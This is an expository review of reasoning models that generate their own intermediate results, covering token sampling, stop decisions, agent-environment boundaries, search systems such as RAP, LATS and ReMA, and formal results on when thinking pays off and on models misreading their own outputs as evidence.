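# Language models as both agent and environment in self-directed reasoning loops

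## What the model controls in a self-directed reasoning loop

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers now train many of these models to write at length before they answer, dividing a problem into parts, working through them and reviewing the work. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the text it writes between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

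A model writing a trace fills roles that most automated systems keep separate. It chooses each next step, such as splitting the problem, computing, checking, going back or answering (a reasoning action). It also writes down the result of that step (a self-generated result) and decides when to stop (the stop decision). A run is a self-directed reasoning loop if one model does all this and no tool, program or person reports anything back before the answer. Such a run can be thousands of words long.

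### From probabilities to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes a single step. The model takes in its context, meaning all the tokens so far, gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and converts the scores into probabilities. One token joins the end of the context and the calculation starts again. The possibilities multiply fast, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of twenty tokens.

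The model's calculation ends with a probability for each possible next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes this output as "a measure, not a point". A separate procedure, the decoding rule, then chooses one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting, T, adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, which brings sampling close to greedy decoding, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

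The vocabulary includes an end token, and generation stops when the decoding rule selects it. Stopping is therefore a token choice like any other, with its own probability at every point in the trace. This set-up does not guarantee that the end token will ever be selected. Aboulalaâ notes that a model produces finite texts with certainty only if it reaches the end token after finitely many steps with probability one; otherwise, some of the probability belongs to texts that never end.

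### The loop with an environment, and without one

Researchers usually describe systems that act in terms taken from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the standard account. An agent in some state takes an action. The environment computes the new state and returns it with a reward, a number for how good that state is. The book's definition of an agent includes observing the effects of its actions.

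When the agent is a language model, ordinary code called the harness connects it to the environment. In Hydari and Iqbal's version of the loop, the model writes text, the harness parses an action from it, the environment carries out the action, and an observation is added to the context for the next round. In their running example, a customer-support agent handles a refund. If the agent looks up the order, the observation is whatever the order database holds at that moment, even if the model gave that result a low probability. The observation is useful because it can differ from what the model predicted.

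One halfway case is a language world model, a language model that stands in for an environment. Another agent picks the action, and the model predicts what that agent would have seen. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) explains that these predictions replace observations in the history the agent uses to choose its next actions. The paper also points out that real observations can leave out part of what happened. Deleting a file, for example, changes the disk even if the computer prints no message, but a text simulation has no disk to change.

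Van Duijn and colleagues describe a single model that chooses the action, produces the next state and assigns the reward, with a separate prompt for each. A self-directed reasoning loop uses no separate prompts. The model chooses a step and writes its result in the same unbroken text, often in the same sentence. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning strategies, allows for this in passing by listing "the same LLM" as a possible environment, alongside an external tool or a trained model.

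### One multiplication, twice

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A model working alone might first split the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. It writes 340 and 68 for these products and adds them to get 408. It can then check the result or skip the check. If it checks, it might calculate 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17, which gives 408 again. Then it gives the answer and produces the end token.

If the model instead writes 78 where 68 belongs, the sum becomes 418. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, the trace reads just as smoothly as before, and nothing in the run contradicts the 78. A check may catch the error, but the check is also text from the same model. Calculating 17 × 25 and subtracting 17 would give 408, and the model would then have to choose between 408 and 418 based only on its own writing. Repeating the original split could just as easily produce 78 again, which would look like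 confirmation.

Today's strong models get a calculation this small right, but the way models do arithmetic makes such errors possible. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research which found that language models calculate with a bag of heuristics, each suited to a narrow pattern of numbers, rather than a general algorithm. If a model gives 68 a probability of 95 percent after "17 × 4 =" and 78 the remaining 5 (treating each number as one token), greedy decoding never writes 78. Sampling writes it once in twenty runs on average at temperature 1, about three times in a thousand at temperature 0.5, and nearly one time in five at temperature 2. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would write 78 every time, because a cautious decoding rule favours the most probable answer whether or not it is correct.

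*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for training language agents, includes a setting where the model solves grade-school word problems with a calculator. When the model requests 17 × 4, a program does the multiplication and 68 enters the context, even if the model was more likely to write 78. The calculator returns the correct product, but the model still chooses what to calculate. If it requests 17 × 14 by mistake, it gets a correct 238, adds it to 340 and arrives at 578. It can also copy 68 as 86 in the next line, though the correct product is still in the context next to the wrong one.

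### Token by token and step by step

Papers on reasoning models often state that the environment in such a run is deterministic, which is true at the level of tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added to the end, so each action has only one possible outcome, and all the randomness is in the choice of token. *TDRM* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes the transition simply as concatenation.

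At this level, the environment only records what the model writes. If the model's action is to write the token 78 as the answer to 17 × 4, the next state contains 78 with probability one, as it would any other token the model chose. This certainty has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

Results can be right or wrong at the level of steps. *TDRM* also moves to this level and treats a whole new sentence as one action. In ordinary agents, the token and step levels are clearly separate. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents that act in external environments, models the environment as advancing once per complete action, so the environment does not change while the model is still generating its request token by token. A self-directed run has no clear point at which the environment advances. The request ends and the result begins somewhere in the middle of a line, and only a reader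 can tell where.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write h for the text so far, a for the step and o for its result. With a tool, the model supplies the probability of the step, p(a | h), and the tool supplies the result given the step. A working calculator gives 68 with probability one. Without a tool, the probability of the step and its result together is

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a),

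and both factors come out of the same model. The second factor has taken over the job of the environment. It expresses which result is likely to follow such a step in text, and in the imaginary model above it gives 68 only 95 percent. Errors enter through that gap. If the three results in the example (340, 68 and 408) each had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the whole chain would come out right about 86 percent of the time. A chain of fifty such results would do so about 8 percent of the time. Real traces depart from this in both directions, since a model can go back and repair a slip, and a slip still in the context can also breed others.

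### What stays outside the model

Even here the model does not control everything. A user supplies the question. An operator or an application chooses the decoding rule and the temperature, and the model cannot lower its own temperature for a delicate calculation. The system's design sets the context length. According to Aboulalaâ, when a model generates text past that limit, each new token depends only on the most recent stretch, and the model can no longer use anything earlier, including the question.

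The token cap, a limit on output length, is also external, but formal descriptions tend not to separate it clearly from the model's decision to stop. For example, *Hista and Numca* (2026) defines a state as terminal if the model produces the end token or the text reaches the maximum length. That is enough for the accounting in training, but it doesn't distinguish runs the model finished from runs that were cut off. Without the cap, some runs would repeat themselves forever, and these are called non-terminating loops.

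Hydari and Iqbal add that the output depends on the random numbers used in sampling and the numerical details of the machines that serve the model. If all of these are fixed, along with the model and its context, the output is fully reproducible. This is hard to arrange for an agent with tools, because a web page it reads can change between runs. A self-directed run reads no web pages, so an engineer with full control of the machine could in principle replay it exactly. The replay would contain the same 78, so agreement between the two runs would not be evidence that 78 is correct.

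Past training causes the most misunderstanding, because readers may take it to mean that a reasoning model still gets feedback when it answers a user. Developers commonly train reasoning models with rewards from outside. Yang and colleagues describe programs that compare the final answer with a known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. The model worked with this feedback, in a sense, during training. When a user asks it a question, it no longer has the answer key, only the habits that the rewards left in its parameters.

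Even in training, feedback usually comes late. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formalises a set-up in which every token before the end token receives zero reward, and the end token receives the score for the complete response. So the model's intermediate results go uncorrected as it writes them in training too. If a trace contains the wrong value 78 and a second slip happens to cancel it, the final 408 receives full reward, and training reinforces both slips along with the rest of the trace. Some developers score each step separately, which reduces this problem but requires people or other programs to judge the steps.

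### Where authors put the boundary

Because one model acts as both agent and environment, the line between them is a matter of convention, and conventions differ. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, draws the line "at the model's generation interface". Everything the model writes in one go, including its reasoning, counts as a single action. Everything that handles the text afterwards (the tools, the memory and the harness) belongs to the environment. This suits MiniMax's aim of training one model inside hundreds of different agent programs without having to know how each one works.

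Narayanan and colleagues draw the line differently in *Aviary*, counting only interactions with the external environment as actions. They treat internal reasoning, memory retrieval and the temperature as part of the machinery that produces the action, whereas the MiniMax report puts memory retrieval on the other side of the line. They acknowledge that earlier authors had treated reasoning as a kind of internal action and that the field has no agreed framework.

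Other papers adopt the remaining options. *DeepAgent* (2025) lists internal thought as one of four types of action, alongside searching for a tool. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a default "language environment" in which the model acts by picking tokens and from which it can switch to external environments such as a calculator. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, treat the process of generating text as the environment. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) separates thought actions from those that affect how the response is evaluated.

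In the multiplication example, the MiniMax definition treats the whole run from the split to 408 as one action. *Aviary* counts only handing over the answer as an action, while Zheng and colleagues count every token as one. None of these definitions is mistaken, but "the agent received no feedback from its environment" means something different under each. Under the token-level definition it is hardly ever true, because the environment returns the text after every token.

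It is more robust to classify a run by who or what wrote each part of the context. Van Duijn and colleagues recall a philosophical argument that a notebook is part of its owner's thinking if the owner reliably consults it. A reasoning trace is that kind of notebook. When an agent uses a calculator, some of the entries come from the calculator, but in a self-directed reasoning loop the model writes every entry after the question. This is true wherever a paper draws the line between agent and environment.

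## Systems that give one model the steps, the results and the stop

Since 2022, researchers have built systems that split this loop into parts and assign each part to either a language model or ordinary code. They usually compare these systems with plain chain-of-thought prompting, sometimes with a few worked examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting is already a self-directed reasoning loop, so the comparisons mostly measure what changes when something else takes over part of the loop. The results from before 2025 are now of historical interest, because they come from models that were not trained to reason at length, and today's models are far stronger.

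### A separate model for the stop decision

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an early system that explicitly decides when to stop. The system answers questions from a supplied list of statements, using separately trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model.

1. The selection model reads the question and the statements and outputs the labels of the statements it wants to combine. Code swaps in their text, which leaves the model almost no room to make up a premise.
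2. The inference model reads the selected statements, but not the question, and writes something that follows from them. Code adds this to the list.
3. A third model, the halter, reads the question with the new inference and answers yes or no to the prompt "Do you know the answer?" After a no, another round begins. After a yes, the halter picks the answer option closest to the inference.
4. If a set number of rounds passes without a yes, code returns "Unknown".

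One example asks what would most reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways, and the inference model combines them. In the next round, the selection model adds a statement that more pathways mean less congestion. The inference model concludes that more runways reduce congestion, which matches one of the answer options.

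A fourth model scores partial traces. Code uses the scores for a beam search, which generates several next steps for each trace and keeps only the best-scoring traces. All four models learned from existing proofs. For the science questions, for instance, the halter learned to output "no" after every intermediate step of a proof and "yes" after the last.

On ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems that need up to five steps, the full system got 88.1 percent right. A model of the same size that wrote a proof and then an answer got 65.4 percent. Creswell and Shanahan also tested systems with only some of these parts. A model that wrote only the proof, with the halter attached, got 79.9 percent, and selection, inference and the halter without the search got 78.3 percent. Separating selection from inference therefore did not raise accuracy by itself, but adding the halter and the search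 did. The halter both decides when to answer and produces the answer, and these figures do not show how much each job contributed.

The separation stopped the system from inventing premises. On science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, the model that wrote proof and answer together made up facts in 60 percent of problems, while the selection-inference system made up none. The halter was the weaker part on the science questions. Given correct proofs, it answered nearly every logic problem correctly but only 88.8 percent of the science questions.

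Returning "Unknown" also distinguishes unfinished runs from finished ones, which a plain token cap does not do. When Creswell and Shanahan excluded the "Unknown" answers, accuracy on the remaining science questions was 87.5 percent without the irrelevant statements and 83.7 percent with them.

### One model as planner and world model

Reasoning via planning, or RAP, uses a single model to generate both the steps and their results. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one prompt to make Meta's LLaMA-33B propose actions and another to make it predict the state that would follow, without a simulator.

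Code outside the model runs Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that grows a tree of possible continuations. In each iteration, the code moves down the tree to a promising endpoint, where the model proposes several actions and predicts the state after each. The code then repeatedly takes the action with the highest reward, with the model predicting each new state, until the branch ends or reaches a depth limit. The code uses the rewards along the path to update the value of every action on it. After a fixed number of iterations, it returns a path, typically the one with the highest reward.

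On the way down, the code picks the action a in state s with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s′)).

Q is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) counts the visits to the current state, N(s′) counts the visits to the state the action leads to, and w is a fixed weight that the model does not set. Suppose a state has had ten visits, eight through an action worth 0.6 and two through an action worth 0.4. With w = 1, the totals are about 1.14 and 1.47, so the code chooses the less visited action. With w = 0.1, they are about 0.65 and 0.51, so it chooses the more visited one.

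The most striking results came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks into a required arrangement. With chain-of-thought prompting, LLaMA-33B solved 17 percent of the problems that need two moves, 2 percent of those that need four and none that need six. With 20 iterations of RAP it solved 100, 88 and 42 percent. Sampling ten chain-of-thought plans and counting a problem as solved if any worked gave only 23, 7 and 0 percent. GPT-4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, reached 50, 63 and 40 percent with chain-of-thought.

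In one case, both methods started on the wrong goal, which blocked the other one. The chain-of-thought run could not backtrack, but the search tried other paths and found a working plan.

Code did more than search in this puzzle. It listed the legal moves in every state and rewarded states that met more of the goal's conditions. Both depended on the model's own description of the blocks, so a wrong prediction could make an illegal move look legal or an unfinished stack look complete. (How accurate such predictions are is a question for separate tests.)

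Hao and colleagues also varied the rewards. The main version, which combined the goal comparison with the probability the model gave to each action, solved 88 percent. Using only the action probabilities gave 46 percent, only the goal comparison 21 percent, and only the model's own rating of each step 14 percent. With no reward, the system solved 2 percent, even though the model still had the tree search and the list of legal moves.

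On grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, unlike in Blocksworld, the code could neither list the legal next steps nor compare a state with the goal. The model wrote a sub-question, answered it several times, and received a higher reward when the answers agreed. The model ended each branch by marking its last sub-question with a set phrase, and the code ended the search. RAP reached 48.6 percent with ten iterations, against 29.4 percent for chain-of-thought. Self-consistency, which here sampled ten chains and took the most common answer, reached 46.8 percent. Combining the answers from all RAP iterations raised its score to 51.6 percent. RAP's lead over self-consistency was thus about two to five points, which suggests that the rules and the goal check in the code produced a good part of the Blocksworld gain, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

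### Letting the model direct the search

In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) dropped the fixed weight and asked the model where to search. They used Countdown, where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and Sudoku, where the player fills a grid without repeating a value in any row, column or block.

Game code lists the legal moves and the model scores each one. The code plays the best-scoring move, computes the new position exactly, and stores the other moves in a queue ordered by score. Before each further move, the model decides whether to continue on this path or explore another. If it switches, the code takes the highest-scoring move from the queue. The run ends when the game is won or the token limit is reached. The model therefore controls the direction of the search, but not the results or when the run stops.

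Herr and colleagues compared this with three fixed methods. A breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts keeps the five best states at each level and never returns to the ones it drops. Best-first search always expands the state with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search uses a constant, C, with the same role as RAP's w. The table gives the percentage of runs won with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. It omits Tree of Thoughts, which trailed on Countdown and won no games on the largest versions of either puzzle.

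| Model | Search method | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 7 numbers | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Best-first | 49.5 | 11.1 | 41.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Monte Carlo, C = 0.5 | 60.0 | 32.6 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | LLM-First Search | 63.2 | 47.4 | 96.8 | 2.2 |
| o3-mini | Best-first | 52.6 | 13.3 | 61.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Monte Carlo, C = 0.5 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 90.5 | 4.2 |
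| o3-mini | LLM-First Search | 70.5 | 78.9 | 96.8 | 25.3 |

The small gaps mean little. Most of these percentages are consistent with 19 games played five times each. If that was the setup, the three-point lead on five-number Countdown with GPT-4o is a difference of three runs out of 95. The much larger gaps on the hardest games with o3-mini are the best evidence here that a stronger model can direct its own search.

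Part of that gap may come from the constant C. Herr and colleagues chose C = 0.5 from tests with GPT-4o and kept it for o3-mini, which may have needed a different value. With GPT-4o, Monte Carlo tree search solved the small Sudoku in every run at C = 0.5, in about 2 percent of runs at C = 1 and in none at C = 2.5. They see this sensitivity as an argument for their method, since a fixed constant needs new tuning for every task and model.

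The methods also differ in what the model scores. In LLM-First Search, the model rates the legal moves in a position. In best-first search, it rates the position. In the Monte Carlo version, it supplies both a preference among moves and a value for the position reached. The win rates do not separate the effect of this scoring from that of letting the model decide when to switch paths.

### Choosing whether to plan at all

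A model in a self-directed loop can also choose how much planning to do. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this by using reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model together. One copy, the planner, writes instructions, and the other, the solver, follows them to reach an answer. In the basic version, each writes once and they receive no outside input during the run.

During training, the solver earned 1 point for a correct answer. It lost half a point for a wrong answer in the required format and a full point for a wrong answer in any other format. The planner's reward was the average correctness of the solver's attempts, minus a penalty if the planner wrote out an answer itself.

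In one experiment, Wan and colleagues had the planner choose among three labelled actions. DECOMPOSE split the problem into parts, REWRITE put it in simpler terms, and EMPTY passed it to the solver unchanged. They trained one pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models and one pair of 8-billion-parameter models. The 1B planner soon settled on EMPTY, while the 8B planner used the more elaborate actions on harder problems.

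Wan and colleagues explain the small model's choice as a way "to avoid formatting penalties". But the decoding software already forced the planner's output into a valid structure, so it is unclear which penalties they mean. Another possible reason is that the solver shrank along with the planner. If a 1B solver gains nothing from a 1B planner's advice, doing nothing is the sensible choice. Pairing a small planner with a large solver would help distinguish these explanations.

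The main results are better evidence about splitting the work in two. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, ReMA averaged 53.1 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained to plan first and then solve averaged 50.8 percent, and the original model with chain-of-thought averaged 50.2 percent. All of ReMA's gain over chain-of-thought came from two small competition sets, with four more correct answers on each. When the task was to judge which of two responses is better, the single trained Qwen model scored 72.4 percent and ReMA scored 70.2 percent.

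Wan and colleagues then used one set of weights for both roles over several turns, with a different instruction for each role. This comes close to a self-directed loop. Under some limits on the number and length of turns, training raised average test accuracy by about five points. Under other limits, the model filled its turns with repetition or began to produce empty replies.

### Letting the environment contradict the model

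Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) keeps the tree search but takes the results from an outside environment. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the code picks a node and the model proposes several actions from it. The environment carries them out and returns observations. The model scores each new node after reading the observation, and the score rises if the same action came up repeatedly among the samples. The search continues to an end state and updates the values along the path. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, which it reads in later attempts. The search stops when an attempt succeeds or after a set number of attempts.

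The gain was clearest in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8 percent of the problems with LATS, 63.1 percent with RAP and 46.9 percent with chain-of-thought. Running the code gave real feedback, but a language model had written the tests used during the search, so a wrong program could pass if the tests contained the same mistake. The benchmark's own tests were used only to score the final program.

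Outside information helped less on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. LATS answered 63 percent of 100 such questions correctly with a search tool and 62 percent from the model's memory alone. RAP dropped from 60 to 54 percent when Zhou and colleagues added the tool. The best result, 71 percent, came from trying memory first and searching only after a failure.

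The environment reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and the system relied on this to detect failed attempts. With up to 50 attempts per question, such feedback helps a great deal, and it is not available for an ordinary user's question. Removing the model's own scores still lowered accuracy from 63 to 37 percent, while removing the written notes lowered it only to 58 percent.

Many environments give no clear signal of progress. A web page or a terminal returns text, and that text may not show whether the task is finished. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, have the agent define the states it wants to reach. It works in this order:

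1. The agent writes a chain of predicates, checkable statements about what should become true, ending with the goal.
2. It chooses an action meant to make the next predicate true, and the environment returns an observation.
3. A validator compares the observation with the plan and counts how many of the next predicates now hold. One action can satisfy several, as when a short program computes both an athlete's average pace and the distance that follows from it.
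4. If none holds, the agent tries another action. After a set number of failures, it rewrites the rest of the plan.

The run succeeds when the validator accepts the goal. The agent chooses its own definition of progress, but it commits to that definition before seeing the observation, which can prove it wrong. The validator is also a language model, so it can misread the evidence. Its decision to accept or reject the goal matched the correctness of the final answer 79 percent of the time on HotPotQA and 60 percent on MuSiQue, which needs longer chains of facts.

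On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the method scored 59.2 with GPT-4, compared with 47.9 for the best earlier method without extra training. The gap widened on the longest tasks, where the scores were 50.4 and 34.8. On TravelPlanner, 61.7 percent of its trip plans met every requirement, compared with 15.0 percent for the best competing method with the same model. However, the agent received only options that already satisfied the constraints in that benchmark, so code had already done much of the checking.

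Jeong and colleagues also replaced the validator with one that accepted everything. The ScienceWorld score fell from 59.2 to 15.7, and the MuSiQue score from 51.9 to 10.1. On TravelPlanner, where the filter remained, a separate score fell less, from 96.7 to 75.0. The researchers rescaled these results with factors computed from the recorded runs, so the sizes of the drops are estimates.

### Tracing a gain or a failure to one part

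The six systems divide the work in different ways:

| System | Who picks the next step | Who supplies the result | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference, Creswell and Shanahan | Selection model, then search code | Inference model | Halter or step limit |
| RAP, Hao and colleagues | Model and search code | The same model | Iteration limit |
| LLM-First Search, Herr and colleagues | Model | Game code | Win or token limit |
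| ReMA, single-turn, Wan and colleagues | Planner and solver models | Solver model | Solver model |
| LATS, Zhou and colleagues | Model and search code | Environment | Success signal or attempt limit |
| State-Centric Decision Process, Jeong and colleagues | Model | Environment, read by a model | Validator or attempt limit |

Comparing whole systems can show that one does better on a particular task with a given model and budget, but rarely why, since several parts usually change at once. LATS, for example, differs from RAP in where the results come from, how the model scores them and whether it writes notes on failures, so the 20-point gap on HumanEval can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

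Cost changes as well. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of such methods, point out that reported gains mix the size of the model with the expense of scoring and checking. They propose reporting the approximate cost of each question as

2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V,

where P₁ and T₁ are the parameters and tokens of the model that reasons, P₂ and T₂ those of the model that scores, and V is the cost of outside checks. If a search writes 20 traces as long as a single chain-of-thought answer, and the same model processes as many tokens again to score them, it costs about 40 times as much. An equal number of "iterations" and "samples" therefore need not mean equal effort.

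The gains also depend on the task. Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, but only marginal gains in open-ended writing. If the scores are a poor guide to correctness, searching longer can lower accuracy, because it finds more wrong answers that score well. Nearly all the gains above come from tasks with a definite answer or goal.

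Failures are harder still to trace, because a failed Blocksworld problem counts the same whether the model predicted a wrong state, scored a good move badly or ran out of iterations. Jeong and colleagues can trace failures in more detail because their system records which predicate each run could not satisfy. They attribute about 76 percent of the MuSiQue failures to a search tool that did not find the needed passage. Failed runs had typically completed 60 to 64 percent of their steps, but whether a step counts as complete depends on the same fallible validator.

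## Mathematical results on thinking, self-generated evidence and termination

In a mathematical model of a reasoning loop, the author specifies every part, unlike in a built system. A proof about such a model is certain, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved such results about an agent's choice to keep thinking, its use of its own text as evidence, and whether its run ever ends.

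### Thinking as an action

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado study why an agent that learns only from rewards would come to think, when a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent. They start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical description of such an agent. An MDP has five components:

- S, the set of environment states
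- A, the set of environment actions
- p, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- r, the reward function, which gives the reward for taking an action in a state
- γ, the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step the agent waits for it

A thought MDP adds three more:

- T, the set of thought states
- C, the set of thought actions
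- p_T, the thought transition function, which gives the next thought state from the current environment state, thought state and thought action

The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes in the environment state s and the thought state τ and selects either an environment action or a thought action. An environment action yields a reward and changes only s, while a thought action yields no reward and changes only τ. The policy's value v(s, τ) is the average total discounted reward it collects starting from s and τ. In a language model, the thought state is the text that is not scored as part of the answer, and a thought action adds a token to it.

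Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action leads to exactly one thought state, as in a token-level reasoning trace. They also assume that no reward is negative and that, from every state, some policy has a chance of reaching a positive reward.

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks. To see why, suppose an optimal policy takes k thought actions in state s before it acts, which moves it from thought state τ to τ′. The thoughts earn nothing and leave s unchanged, so

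v(s, τ) = γᵏ v(s, τ′).

If a policy takes three thoughts to get from thought state τ to τ′ before acting, a discount of 0.9 leaves it with 0.9³ = 0.729 of the value v(s, τ′). The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the thought state, so another policy could do immediately from τ what the first does from τ′, and collect the full v(s, τ′). Because v(s, τ′) is positive, the second policy is strictly better, so the first is not optimal. A policy that thinks forever collects nothing, so it cannot be optimal either.

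The proof relies on the better policy being available. A learning agent usually starts with a worse one, and Hanna and Corrado's Theorem 5 shows when such an agent gains from thinking. They analyse policy iteration, a procedure that computes the value of the current policy and then switches, in each state, to whichever action looks best if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. The two kinds of action have these values:

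- an environment action a is worth r(s, a) + γ × the average of v(s′, τ), where s′ is the next environment state
- a thought action leading to τ′ is worth γ v(s, τ′)

If the procedure replaces an environment action with a thought, then γ v(s, τ′) must exceed the value of every environment action, including the one the policy used before, so v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ). The procedure therefore introduces a thought only if the agent already acts better in some other thought state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the policy earns 0.3 on average from τ, no single change of environment action would raise that above 0.4, and the policy earns 0.8 from τ′. Thinking first has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.4, so the improved policy thinks.

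The same comparison determines when to stop thinking. Suppose one more thought would raise the value of acting from 0.8 to 0.85. With a discount of 0.9, the later action is worth only 0.765, so the agent should act now. With a discount of 0.99, it is worth about 0.84, so the agent should think again. Without a discount, any gain, however small, justifies another thought.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theorem with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right end. The initial policy always moves the agent left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, the agent first thinks, which switches it to the second thought state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions but still thinks first when far away. After ten rounds it never thinks, because the policy has improved and thinking is no longer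 needed to make up for its flaws.

To check whether language models meet the condition, the researchers gave eleven models sums of five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 5 percent correctly without intermediate steps and 96 percent when the prompt included the correct intermediate sums. Llama-2-7B improved from 0 to 49 percent, and every other model improved too. Because the researchers supplied the intermediate sums, the model had only one addition left to do. The test therefore measures how much a correct thought improves accuracy, but not whether the model can produce that thought itself, as it must in a self-directed loop.

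### Rewards that favour thinking forever

These results depend on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose instead that every environment action gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, with a discount factor of 0.9. Acting immediately is worth −1. Acting after ten thoughts is worth −0.9¹⁰, or about −0.35, because discounting shrinks losses as well as gains. Never acting is worth 0, so the best policy is to think forever.

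A similar problem could arise in training if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a run that never answers 0. For a model with a 30 percent chance of being right, answering would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is less than the 0 for thinking endlessly. If a wrong answer earns 0 instead, as Hanna and Corrado's second assumption requires, any chance of being right makes answering the better choice. Their third assumption rules out the case where no positive reward is within reach, in which acting and thinking would both be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

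Wan and colleagues deducted points for wrong answers when training their solver, so their rewards do not satisfy the second assumption. These deductions did not necessarily encourage endless reasoning, since a trace without an answer presumably lost points too.

### Reading one's own output as evidence

A thought changes the text that the model reads next, and a model trained on other people's text can draw wrong inferences from its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which do not include the expert's knowledge. The model works well as a passive predictor because, when the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

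Now the model must choose without any information, so it picks a box at random. If it then processes its own choice the same way as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The effect does not depend on a perfect expert. Take two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and an expert who picks A with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is not. The model picks A at random and reads the pick as an expert's. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

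(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Nothing has happened to justify the change from 0.5. The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, written do(A), meaning that its value came from outside the process that normally produces it. Unlike an expert's pick, the model's random pick does not depend on the truth and so carries no information about it. Its factor therefore drops out of the formula, and the probability stays at 0.5.

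Each A that the model treats as an expert's choice multiplies the odds by nine, so a second A raises the probability to about 0.988 and a third to about 0.999. The model also becomes more likely to pick A again. Without outside results, half of all such runs approach certainty in the wrong hypothesis.

Outside results help, but they must first outweigh the false evidence. Suppose a right pick succeeds 75 percent of the time and a wrong one 25 percent. The table gives the probability of A after the model has picked it at random.

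| Result of the pick | Pick read as an expert's | Pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After a failure, the model that misreads its own pick still favours A by three to one.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines, the same success rates and an expert who chooses the best machine 60 percent of the time. When the agent treated its past choices as the expert's, one of three runs settled on the best machine. Another played the same wrong machine for the last 18 of its 20 rounds, although that machine rarely paid out. When the agent treated its choices as interventions, all three runs mostly played the best machine by the end. Three runs of each kind illustrate the calculation but are too few to measure how often the failure occurs.

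The same reasoning applies to text. A language model learns from writers who knew things that their text does not mention. If it generates a word and then treats it as written by such a writer, it infers hidden facts from its own guess. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model chooses an action and keeps it in its context, and an expert then reveals what they would have done there. The training penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action. This teaches the model to continue from its own choices without treating them as evidence. The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices, so recordings alone are generally not enough.

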